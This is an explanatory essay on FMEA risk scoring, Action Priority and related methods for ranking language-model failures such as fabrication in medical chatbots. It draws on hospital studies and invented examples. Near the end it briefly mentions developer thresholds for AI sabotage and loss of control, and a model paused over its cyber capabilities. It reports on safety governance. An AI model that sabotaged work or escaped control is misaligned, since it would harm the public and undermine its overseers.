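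Faught, Klages and colleagues at Ohio State University's medical centre were interested in using a language model to advise staff on department policies and professional guidelines, and they analysed it in *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*. Six medical physicists listed ways it could fail. They then rated the combined list independently, and the team averaged their ratings.

The six physicists came up with 22 failure modes, but only one appeared on all six lists, the model's limited ability to handle updates to policies and procedures. Eleven came from a single physicist. A developer who asked one colleague for a list would probably miss many of the failures a group would find, and a seventh physicist might well have added more. The Geneva reviewers agreed fairly well partly because they all worked from the same list, but writing such a list is a separate task that seems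 to need several people.

Fourteen of the 22 failure modes had an RPN of at least 125, the level at which TG-100 recommends more attention. This cut-off selects almost two-thirds of the list, so the team would still have to work through the failures in order.

Faught and colleagues also had a language model list ten failure modes for the tool and rate them. Six matched the physicists' list. For those six, the model's RPNs differed from the physicists' by up to 144 points, but the model and the physicists always agreed on whether a failure scored above 125. This agreement is weak evidence that the model can rate failures, because it scored nine of its ten above 125.

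### What AI-FMEA leaves unquantified

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed a broader version called AI-FMEA, which covers AI agents and networks of agents as well as single models. Their summary lists 12 failure modes, with typical causes, possible signs and controls for each. For "hallucination/unsupported generation", the signs are contradictions with sources and missing citations, and the controls include checking where a claim came from.

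A team could copy much of this into the early columns of an FMEA worksheet, but the list has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, and therefore no RPNs. A developer can use it to look for failures but not to decide whether to fix hallucinations before, say, failures of outside tools. The signs of failure can't replace a detection rating either. Missing citations, for example, may indicate a fabrication, but the rating depends on how often someone who looks for them finds the error.

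Leaving out occurrence makes sense because reports of AI incidents usually don't state how many tasks the system handled, so they can't provide a rate. Pan and colleagues use such reports only to classify causes. They suggest measuring the risk of safety violations as the probability of a violation times its average severity, but they don't apply this measure to the 12 failure modes, and it has no separate term for detection.

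A team would need to add entries as well as ratings to the list before using it for the public health chat. Fabrication fits under hallucination, but misconception echoing, which has the chat's highest RPN, has no entry of its own.

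## Objections to the risk priority number and the replies

Critics of the RPN say that its arithmetic is invalid and that different teams get different answers. Bowles set out most of the arithmetical objections in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), which calls the method "seriously flawed". Wheeler, in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), called the scores "utter and complete nonsense". Defenders accept much of this but think a rough score can still help a team decide. In the examples below, (9, 2, 2) means a failure rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection.

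### Multiplying ratings

FMEA ratings are ordinal, so they show order but not the size of the steps between ratings. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler compares this to temperature, where it makes no sense to call 60°F three-quarters as hot as 80°F because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Multiplication needs equal steps and a true zero, which FMEA ratings lack.

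The order of a list ranked by RPN can depend on how the team labels its scales. A failure rated (9, 2, 2) has an RPN of 36 and ranks below one rated (4, 4, 4), which has an RPN of 64. Suppose the team relabels every rating *x* as 2ˣ, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 4, 8. Each scale still puts failures in the same order, and an ordinal scale conveys only that order. But the scores are now 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, so the more severe failure ranks first even though the team has learned nothing new about either one.

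The best reply is that labels aren't arbitrary if the team defines them in numbers. Those definitions then determine the right arithmetic, which may not be multiplication. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) gives the example of two failures rated (3, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 5). The second happens twice as often, but its RPN is only a quarter higher, at 75 compared with 60.

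If every step on all three scales doubles the underlying quantity, the harm is proportional to

2ˢ × 2ᴼ × 2ᴰ = 2^(S + O + D)

so the team should add the ratings. The failure rated (9, 2, 2) then scores 13 and the one rated (4, 4, 4) scores 12. *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept* proposed an "improved" score of this kind, and Ciani and colleagues note that the 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, includes the sum for ratings on a logarithmic scale.

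In the invented example, each step on the severity and occurrence scales represents a doubling, but a step on the detection scale does not. Multiplying the ratings ranked misconception echoing (216) above fabrication (160) in the public health chat, but multiplying the figures behind the ratings reverses the order. Per 10,000 answers, echoed misconceptions cause 120 × 0.9 × 10 = 1,080 units of harm and fabrications cause 40 × 0.5 × 100 = 2,000.

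A doubling scale for detection would correct this. A share of 0.5 or more would get a 10, a share from 0.25 up to 0.5 would get a 9, and each further halving would lower the score by one. The sums would then be 22 for fabrication, 20 for misconception echoing and 19 for recall errors.

Many teams couldn't make this correction because their scales define ratings in words. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) reproduces a widely used occurrence scale in which a 3 means "very few failures likely" and a 4 means "few failures likely". The objection stands for scales like this one, because nobody can say how many times more common failures are at 4 than at 3, and so nobody can tell whether to add or multiply the ratings.

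### Gaps and ties

RPNs run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of those values can occur. No multiple of 11 is possible, for example. The highest six are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720, so the gaps between neighbouring scores in this group range from 9 to 100 points. Franceschini and Galetto add that a score out of 1,000 looks more precise than the three ratings out of 10 used to calculate it.

The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 scores, so many combinations tie. The scores 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations. Wheeler gives the example of failures with an RPN of 360 on the car industry's scales. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage. Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is equally common but that they can't catch at that stage.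 Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, points out a tie between (10, 1, 9) and (1, 10, 9), which both score 90.

The gaps between possible scores don't matter to a team that only wants to know what to fix first, because they don't affect the order. They do mislead people who treat the score as an amount, for example by reporting a fall from 1,000 to 900 as ten times the improvement of a fall from 810 to 800. They also make cut-offs harder to interpret. A score of 360 out of 1,000 is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 combinations of ratings, although it sounds low.

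When the list is short, the team can easily break ties by looking back at the ratings, and ties may not even be a fault. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them removes the gaps between possible scores, but it leaves only 28 scores, and as many as 75 combinations of ratings can share one. Ciani and colleagues criticize the sum for this. But if each step on the scales doubles the harm, failures with equal sums do roughly equal harm and ought to tie. The tie between Wheeler's hazard and cosmetic flaw is bad because most people would say the two differ greatly in importance.

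Ciani and colleagues also compared formulas that use powers and logarithms. Each formula fixed some of the RPN's defects but left others or made them worse, and they concluded that the ordinary RPN is still suitable in many real cases. Their conclusion seems right about gaps and ties, but it doesn't address the objection to multiplying ratings.

### Disagreements of one point

Raising a failure's severity by one point raises its RPN by O × D, which ranges from 1 to 100. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, illustrate this with two failures that both score 192. One more point of severity raises (3, 8, 8) by 64, to 256, but raises (8, 3, 8) by only 24, to 216. Two raters who differ by one point may barely notice that they disagree, but the difference can move a failure several places up the list.

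In the public health chat, no single one-point change would put fabrication above misconception echoing, but two together could. If one rater gave misconception echoing a severity of 3 instead of 4 and fabrication an occurrence of 5 instead of 4, the RPN for misconception echoing would fall from 216 to 162 and the RPN for fabrication would rise from 160 to 200.

A defender can reply that a risk score should behave this way, because an increase in severity does more damage when the failure is common and hard to catch. The 64-point rise is also proportionate if a severity of 4 is a third worse than a severity of 3. But this reply assumes that ratings are proportional to what they measure. If each step on the severity scale doubles the harm, a one-step increase makes both failures twice as harmful but raises one RPN by a third and the other by an eighth.

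A team that keeps the RPN can at least test for the problem by changing each rating by a point or two and checking which failures stay near the top. If fabrication and misconception echoing keep swapping places, the team can't use the ratings to decide which to fix first.

### Severe failures with low scores

Suppose a model very rarely invents a fatal drug dose, and a reviewer nearly always catches it. A team might rate this failure 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives an RPN of 20. The same model often misspells place names and reviewers often miss it, which the team rates (2, 8, 6), for an RPN of 96. Many people would still fix the invented dose first. Franceschini and Galetto raise the same objection using two failures with an RPN of 8, asking whether it is legitimate to treat (8, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) as equally dangerous.

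A low score for a severe failure is sometimes correct. In the staff document assistant, fabrication has a severity of 8 but an RPN of only 16, and it does the least harm on average of the three kinds of error.

A ten-point scale compresses large differences in harm. A severity of 10 makes a score only ten times as high as a severity of 1 would. In the invented example, an uncaught fabrication does about 33 times as much harm as an uncaught recall error, but their severity ratings are 8 and 3. The top band also has no upper limit, so an error that does 400 units of harm and one that does 400,000 both get a 10.

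FMEA's defenders usually reply that teams should never have relied on the RPN alone for severe failures. In a comment on Wheeler's column, William Levinson wrote that a high severity rating, especially where lives are at stake, "automatically demands attention" even if the other two ratings are very low. He called the RPN an aid to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it. Franceschini and Galetto describe one such policy, in which a team examines every failure with a severity above 9 as well as every failure with an RPN above 500.

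The severity rule protects people from the worst omissions, but relying on it means accepting that the RPN can't be trusted to rank severe failures. The rule also works badly when many failures are severe. If all three kinds of error in the health chat get a 10 for their worst effects, the rule selects all of them, and the team has to use the RPN again to choose among them. Wheeler would drop the RPN and sort failures by severity first.

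### Shared causes and the cost of repair

An RPN describes one failure at a time and leaves out how much time or money a repair would take and what else it would fix. Bowles argued that comparing scores generally requires some measure of cost, to show how a reduction on one scale compares with a reduction on another. A team might sensibly fix a failure that scores 180 before one that scores 200 if the first repair takes an afternoon and the second takes three months.

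Shared causes can matter just as much. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), pharmacists at a hospital in Colombo, Sri Lanka, analysed how they dispensed medicines to outpatients. They blamed crowded counters for 29 of the 42 distinct failures in the published table. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), a Finnish team examined the pasteurisation of breast milk and chose a different type of bottle, which it expected to improve four of the five failures on its list. A team that worked down the list in order of RPN might have looked for four separate repairs.

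Some language-model failures share a cause too. A failed search can lead a model to fabricate, so a better search engine could reduce both failed searches and fabrications.

An FMEA worksheet has a column for causes, so a team can group failures by cause and look for repairs that fix several of them. But the team can't reliably compare the groups by adding up their RPNs, because the total depends on how finely it divides the failures. The chat's 300 recall errors have an RPN of 84. If the team splits them equally into wrong doses, dates and names, each group gets an occurrence rating of 6 and an RPN of 3 × 6 × 4 = 72, for a total of 216.

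### Two hospital teams and the same two drugs

The arithmetical objections would matter less if teams reliably agreed on which failures exist and how to rate them. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues tested whether teams agree at two large teaching hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust. They recruited two teams to analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high.

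*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes the experiment in detail. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams followed the same steps and produced similar maps of the process, from the decision to start the drug to the decision to stop or continue it.

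Each team then listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams gave none of the 17 the same RPN. The table shows some of them.

| Failure | First team's RPN | Second team's RPN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nurse identifies the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |
| Patient has no cannula for the drug | 16 | 240 |
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor doesn't check the blood results | 168 | 280 |
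| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |

The second team's scores for the shared failures added up to almost four times the first team's. The teams also ranked the failures in a different order, which wouldn't happen if one team were simply harsher throughout. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. No failure was in both teams' top five. The first team's top five were all about prescribing and monitoring, and three of the second team's were about giving the drug.

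Fixed cut-offs would have made the disagreement worse. At an RPN of 125, the level used in radiotherapy, the first team would have acted on one of the 17 shared failures and the second team on 16.

The teams did have different expertise. Four of the second team's seven members were pharmacists, while the first team included a laboratory manager and a risk manager. This may explain why they thought of different failures, as the Ohio State physicists also did. The difference in scores is still a concern, because a hospital that set up only one team would not have known how much the other team's priorities differed. Two teams are too few to show how much disagreement is typical.

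When teams disagree, at least one must be wrong about something, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Shebl and colleagues therefore ran four tests of validity to check whether the analyses described what really happened in the hospitals.

They first tested the process maps. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and spent two days in the laboratories. The main steps matched those on both teams' maps, so the teams evidently understood the process.

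To test the lists of failures, Shebl and colleagues sent them to the 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but hadn't taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One said the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age, and disagreed with some of the scores. Another questioned the evidence behind the scales, and the third had no complaints. Three replies are too few to show what hospital staff in general would think, but the missing allergy check is a serious gap even though only one doctor raised it.

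The most informative test used the trust's own incident reports. Over three years, 22 relevant reports involved the two drugs. Thirteen described failures that the teams had foreseen, and the other nine described failures that neither team had listed. Of those nine, two involved prescriptions for the wrong route and seven involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

The ratings didn't match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams usually gave severity ratings of 5 to 7, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. The teams' ratings didn't correlate significantly with the reporters' on either scale.

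This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patients' records. At that 6% rate, a failure that happened every month for three years would produce about two reports, so the teams could have been right about frequency. They were also rating a failure's possible effects, whereas the reports recorded its actual effects. But under-reporting doesn't explain why the teams overlooked omitted doses, because staff had reported them.

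In their last test, Shebl and colleagues examined the scoring method itself. They relied on Bowles's arguments to conclude that multiplying the ratings is invalid, and they advised hospitals not to set their safety priorities by FMEA alone.

### Teams in Sri Lanka and Finland

The pharmacists in Colombo also worked in two teams, one of six people and one of seven. The teams shared 24 of the 42 distinct failures in the published table, or 57%, while the English teams shared about a fifth of theirs. Anjalee and colleagues report a higher overlap, 69 of 90 failures, but the 90 is the sum of the two teams' lists, so it counts shared failures twice.

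The overlap may have been better because all the participants were pharmacists in one department, they had attended the same safety workshop five months earlier, and the same researcher led every meeting. These conditions help people produce similar lists, but they may also lead both teams to miss the same things.

Agreement on the scores was worse than in England. One team gave its highest score, 40 out of a possible 100, to counting out the wrong quantity of a medicine, and the other team gave that failure 16. For copying the wrong dose onto a label, the scores were 36 and 6. The rank correlation between the two teams' RPNs is close to zero across the 24 failures that both teams scored, so one team's ranking would have been almost no help in predicting the other's.

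The Geneva reviewers who rated errors in discharge summaries agreed with each other much more than the pharmacists did. But they worked from an agreed list and real summaries, whereas the pharmacists rated failures in general, from experience. A developer who wants consistent ratings should probably show raters actual wrong answers.

FMEA also takes a lot of time. Each English team spent about 42 person-hours in meetings, and the Sri Lankan teams spent 60 and 70. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues tried a lighter version in a Finnish university hospital's department for children and adolescents, with teams of three to six people who met once or twice. Each analysis took two to four hours in total, or 6 to 18 person-hours.

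Even so, staff proposed 19 analyses and completed only eight. Seven weren't done because the participants had no time. In three other cases the person in charge thought an analysis unnecessary, and one unit was interested but couldn't find a suitable process to examine. In the eight completed analyses, staff identified 59 possible failures and planned 52 repairs.

Färlin‐Helin and colleagues judged FMEA suitable for the department, and eight analyses may be a good result for a busy hospital. But they had no comparison group, and they didn't report whether staff carried out the repairs or patients became safer. The first author worked in the department and led every meeting, so another hospital might complete fewer analyses.

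### Keeping the discussion and dropping the product

The Finnish teams planned repairs for nearly everything they found, so the RPN had little effect on which failures they chose to repair. It also had little effect in Colombo, where the teams mostly chose failures for discussion because at least one of the three ratings was high. Most of any benefit these teams got from FMEA must have come from listing failures and talking about them.

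All 13 Sri Lankan pharmacists who took part called the method effective for analysing their work, and 12 said it had made them think harder about their daily practice and patient safety. Only one considered it a waste of time. Twelve also agreed that the failures and scores depended on the experience of the people involved, so most valued the method without believing the scores were objective.

Some of the harshest critics still see some value in FMEA. Shebl and colleagues found it useful to bring different professions together to discuss a process, and said that scores might help guide the discussion. They worried that a team would start working to lower its RPNs instead of protecting patients. Wheeler said that he never uses FMEA, but that going through one before production, when there are no data, "beats the alternative of doing nothing". He would let designers keep the three ratings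 as long as they didn't multiply them.

This is a reasonable defence of FMEA, but it does little to justify the RPN. A developer who has listed 14 ways a medical chatbot could fail still has to choose which to fix first, and teams that benefited from the discussion disagreed about that choice.

### Replacing ratings with measured rates

Developers of language models have an advantage over the hospital teams, because they can often test a system on thousands of questions and count the errors. They can also plant known errors and see how many a reviewer misses. If occurrence and detection are measured rates, multiplying them is valid and gives the rate of uncaught errors.

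Severity is harder to measure, and its rating can still determine the order in which failures are fixed. Using the measured rates for the public health chat, the table multiplies the number of uncaught errors by the severity rating S and, separately, by the same rating relabelled as 2ˢ.

| Kind of error | Uncaught per 10,000 answers | S | Uncaught × S | Uncaught × 2ˢ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabrication | 20 | 8 | 160 | 5,120 |
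| Misconception echoing | 108 | 4 | 432 | 1,728 |
| Recall error | 120 | 3 | 360 | 960 |

Relabelling severity moves fabrication from last place to first, so the ordinal objection holds as long as severity is a rating whose steps have no defined size. Flaig replaces severity with the cost of the failure in money, which can properly be multiplied by a probability. But his formula then divides by 11 − D, where D is still a rating. Improving D from 10 to 5 would divide the estimated loss by six, whatever share of failures the new checks caught. Using the measured share instead of a rating would avoid this problem.

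Using measured rates removes the gaps and makes exact ties rare. Small disagreements do less damage, since an estimate of occurrence that is 10% too high makes the score only 10% too high. Two teams with the same test results should get the same rates if they classify errors the same way. Splitting recall errors into three groups no longer inflates their total, because the three counts add up to the original 300.

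The quantities still depend on each other when rates are measured. Flaig notes that estimates of how often a failure occurs depend on how well the team can detect it. If reviewers recognise only half of the chat's 40 fabrications, they will record 20, and the ones they overlook may be the ones users overlook too.

A team also can't tell from measured rates whether a rare disaster deserves more attention than its average harm suggests, how long a repair will take, or what else the repair will fix. And it can only measure the failures on its list, so the English teams could have had perfect data on every failure they named and still have known nothing about omitted doses.

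## The case for putting severity first

The case for fixing the most severe failure first is that some harms can't be undone or made up for, and that nobody knows how often the rarest errors happen.

### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

Suppose a team has time for only one repair to a health chatbot, and must choose between preventing one fatal overdose and preventing 100,000 wrong dates. Any formula that gives each error a harm score and adds up the scores implies that some number of wrong dates is as bad as a death. Many people reject this because each person who reads a wrong date loses almost nothing, and correcting any number of dates would not help the person who died.

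There is also a practical reason to treat irreversible harm differently. A team that counts errors, fixes the largest group and counts again is learning from its mistakes, which works only if it can recover from them. AI developers also worry about irreversible harm on a larger scale. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

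Suppose a team believes that its chatbot invents a fatal dose somewhere between once in 10,000 answers and once in 10 million, and rates the harm of each at 100,000 units. The expected harm per 10,000 answers is then between 100 and 100,000 units, compared with 360 for recall errors in the hypothetical public health chat. The team can't tell which failure does more harm in total, but it is sure that a single invented fatal dose is worse than a single recall error. One commenter on Wheeler's column argued that accidents often come from a series of events that people had rated as impossible, and Wheeler agreed that such ratings are very subjective.

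But a team that doesn't know a probability can't safely ignore it. Another commenter, Christopher Vallee, described groups that always put their safety resources into work at 1,000 feet because it seems riskier than work at 10 feet. If the work at 1,000 feet is well controlled and the work at 10 feet produces 60 incidents a month, he would improve the work at 10 feet. If one in 1,000 of those incidents were fatal, someone would die about every 17 months. A large enough number of "minor" errors may include a death, so a team rarely has to choose between preventing one death and preventing many trivial errors.

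### Wheeler's severity-occurrence-detection code

Wheeler's alternative to the RPN is to write the three ratings side by side and sort the results. A failure rated (7, 9, 9) gets the code 799. Severity decides the order, occurrence separates failures that are equally severe, and detection breaks any remaining ties. Wheeler uses five levels for each rating, which gives 125 codes. For a team that wants ten levels, he suggests 0 to 9 so that every rating is a single digit.

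Relabelling the scales can change a ranking by RPN but not a ranking by the code, which uses only the order of the ratings. Two failures tie only if all three of their ratings match.

Under strict sorting, however, one point of severity outweighs any difference in the other two ratings. In 2019 a reader of Wheeler's column asked whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. Strict sorting puts 811 first. On the scales in the invented example, the failure coded 811 happens fewer than 6.25 times per 10,000 answers and goes uncaught at most 10% of the time. The failure coded 799 happens at least 800 times per 10,000 answers and goes uncaught 90% of the time, so it does at least 288 times as much total harm. The order could reverse if two raters disagreed about whether a failure's severity is 7 or 8, and the hospital teams often disagreed by much more than one point.

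The next table gives the codes for the invented example, along with the priorities from the car industry's lookup table.

| Deployment | Kind of error | S, O, D | Code | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Public health chat | Fabrication | 8, 4, 5 | 845 | Medium |
| Public health chat | Misconception echoing | 4, 6, 9 | 469 | Medium |
| Public health chat | Recall error | 3, 7, 4 | 374 | Low |
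| Staff document assistant | Fabrication | 8, 2, 1 | 821 | Low |
| Staff document assistant | Search error | 5, 8, 6 | 586 | High |
| Staff document assistant | Misconception echoing | 4, 4, 9 | 449 | Medium |

The code ranks fabrication first in both the chat and the staff assistant. Ranking by expected loss gives the same result in the chat, but in the staff assistant search errors cause about 93% of the expected loss. Only one fabrication per 10,000 answers gets past the citation checks there, compared with 240 search errors.

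A defender of severity-first ranking could reply that it shouldn't be used for the staff assistant. An uncaught fabrication there does five times as much harm as an uncaught search error, so preventing a few search errors can make up for it. This is a good reply, but it limits the rule to harms that can't be offset. Strict sorting has no such limit and treats a step from 7 to 8 in severity the same way as the step from injury to death.

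Tom Hopper, who works in product development, described a compromise in a comment on the column. His teams sort failures into three classes by severity: 9 and 10 (injury or death), 4 to 8 (customer dissatisfaction) and 1 to 3 (barely noticeable). They deal with the most severe class first and use the RPN to rank failures within each class. Wheeler replied that his method already starts by sorting failures by severity.

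Hopper's classes protect against the worst mistake, which is fixing a trivial failure before a lethal one. They change nothing in the invented example, because the top class is empty and fabrication, misconception echoing and search errors all fall in the middle class. The RPN therefore decides their order.

### Action Priority

The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, introduced Action Priority in their joint FMEA handbook of 2019. A team looks up its combination of three ratings in a table, instead of multiplying them, to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. SAE International (2021) added the method to its FMEA standard, which still lets teams use the RPN.

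*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) condenses the handbook's table into a single grid. These are some of its rows.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 9–10 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 9–10 | 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
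| 7–8 | 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 7–8 | 4–5 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| 7–8 | 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 4–6 | 8–10 | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 4–6 | 6–7 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4–6 | 4–5 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 2–3 | 8–10 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 2–3 | 6–7 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou gives three failures, rated in that order, that all have a risk priority number (RPN) of 100. The one rated (10, 5, 2) is High priority, the one rated (2, 10, 5) is Medium and the one rated (5, 2, 10) is Low.

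If a failure is rated High priority, the team must act or write down a strong justification for not acting. For a Medium priority the team should do one or the other, and for a Low priority it may do nothing. The handbook also recommends that management review any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 that is rated High or Medium. Barsalou stresses that the rating is a priority for action and not a measure of risk.

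Action Priority works much better for the staff assistant than Wheeler's code does. Search errors are High, misconception echoing is Medium and fabrication is Low. In the chat, fabrication and misconception echoing are both Medium, so a developer who can fix only one needs another way to choose between them. If the team rated severity by worst effects and gave all three kinds of error in the chat a 10, all three would be High.

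The table gives severity less weight than its reputation suggests. For a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, better detection alone can lower the priority from High to Low. An occurrence of 1 always gives a Low priority, even for a lethal failure that nobody can detect.

That last rule makes sense in a factory, where an occurrence of 1 can mean that the team has made the cause impossible, for example with a fixture that accepts a part only the right way round. The rule is dangerous for a language model. On the invented scale, a lethal error could occur 600 times a day in a chatbot that gives a million answers a day and still get a Low priority. A developer who uses Action Priority should give a 1 only to errors that the system can't make, and few language-model errors meet that condition.

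### Tests of Action Priority against the RPN

Barsalou simulated 10,000 failures with random ratings to test whether Action Priority would give teams less to do than a rule that requires action at an RPN of 100 or more. The RPN rule required action on 5,141 failures. Action Priority rated 3,199 as High, so a team that acted only on those would have 38% fewer failures to deal with. A team that also acted on the Medium ones would have about 5,300, which is not significantly different from the RPN rule's total.

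The two methods often chose different failures, though. Of the Low-priority failures, 625 had an RPN of at least 100, and 249 of the High-priority failures had an RPN below 100. Barsalou argues that the advantage of Action Priority is that more of the work goes to failures with severe consequences, even when the total amount of work is the same.

The simulation can't show which method picks the right failures, because invented ratings have no real outcomes to compare them with. It is also a poor guide to a real team's workload, because real ratings are not spread as evenly as random ones. Random ratings make every combination equally likely, so the share of High failures reflects the grid, in which 322 of the 1,000 possible combinations are High. The cut-off of 100 was only for the study, and Barsalou advises against using one in practice.

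*An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example than the simulation, an analysis of laser cutting at a company that makes car parts. The team rated 4% of the failures High, 29% Medium and 67% Low, whereas 32% were High in the simulation. After fixes such as standard cutting settings and regular visual inspections, the team rated every failure Low.

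Oancea and colleagues say that Action Priority leads to clearer and more consistent decisions than the RPN. Their case doesn't test this, because they didn't rank the same failures both ways. A proper test would have several teams use each method on the same process, then check which failures later caused harm. Without such a test, the best argument for Action Priority is that its table shows explicitly which combinations matter most, so people who disagree can point to a particular row.

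Some rows of the table do look wrong when the ratings are converted to amounts of harm. On the invented scales, a failure rated (3, 7, 10) causes at least 600 units of harm per 10,000 answers, and one rated (7, 2, 5) causes less than 600. Yet the table ranks the first Low and the second Medium. The second failure's higher severity seems a weak justification, because a 7 on that scale means an average harm of 48 to 96 units, which is far from catastrophic.

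### Risk matrices and medical devices

Mistakes like this are common to all methods that sort risks into bands. The simplest such method is a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. He also found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more severe risks are the less likely ones, as they often are.

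A small matrix shows how this happens. Suppose a team calls a failure high-risk if its probability is at least 1% and its harm is at least 100 units, medium-risk if only one of these is true, and low-risk if neither is. A failure with a 0.9% probability and 95 units of harm is low-risk, while one with a 2% probability and 1 unit of harm is medium-risk, although its expected harm is more than 40 times lower. Narrower bands would reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

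Medical device makers still use matrices widely. Their international standard, ISO 14971, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It leaves each manufacturer to decide which combinations are acceptable, and many draw these as a matrix. They use the matrix mainly to decide whether a risk needs reducing, and it is better suited to that than to ranking a long list.

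ISO 14971 has no separate detection score, because detection is already part of the probability of harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 10 of every 10,000 answers and a pharmacist catches 9 of those 10 errors. Only the remaining one can harm a patient, so the manufacturer would estimate the probability of harm from that one. Leaving out a separate detection score avoids a problem with the RPN, which gives detection as much weight as severity.

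The standard also requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences when nobody can estimate a probability, and to judge the risk from those consequences. This is a modest form of severity-first ranking, since it applies only when there is no usable probability. It seems a better way to handle rare errors than ignoring probabilities that a team does know.

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog et al., 2026) adapts these ideas to a chatbot for patients. The system gives each draft answer a safety score inspired by ISO 14971 and a separate score for hallucination. It releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise revises or blocks it. An unsafe answer therefore can't pass by being accurate, as it could if the system multiplied or averaged the scores.

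One of their examples also shows a drawback such a rule can have. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, told her to ask her doctor and added that low doses may be recommended for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Nasarian and colleagues classed this answer as high-risk, with a safety score of 4. Their system's answer tells her to ask her doctor or midwife and leaves out preeclampsia. Clinical guidelines do recommend aspirin for some women at high risk of preeclampsia, so a woman who would benefit loses a reason to raise it with her doctor, and neither score measures that loss.

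### Decision trees for security flaws

Security teams also have far more software flaws than they can fix, and many rank them by a severity score from 0 to 10. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed replacing the score with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC).

In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, an analyst answers these questions:

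1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
3. Does the flaw give an attacker partial or total control of the software?
4. How badly would an attack affect the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four decisions, which range from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately. The team acts at once if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the attack can be automated, gives them total control and threatens something essential. If nobody is known to have exploited a flaw, it may only need tracking, even if it would give attackers total control.

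SSVC therefore considers severity, but not first. Its first question is whether there is evidence that the flaw is already causing trouble, which an analyst can often answer without estimating a probability. A language-model developer could similarly ask whether the error has reached a user, whether anything would have caught it, and whether it could cause a death. But such a decision tree reacts slowly to a new failure. Attacks on software often leave traces, but a patient who follows an invented dose may never report it.

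### Thresholds for releasing AI models

Large AI developers put severity first when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Their published frameworks define a few extreme harms and set a threshold for each.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The risks fall into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Within the weapons category, OpenAI prioritizes tests of biological capabilities because biological attacks could be the most severe. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it.

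OpenAI acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, even if it doesn't know how likely that is. It did so in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out from early tests that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules.

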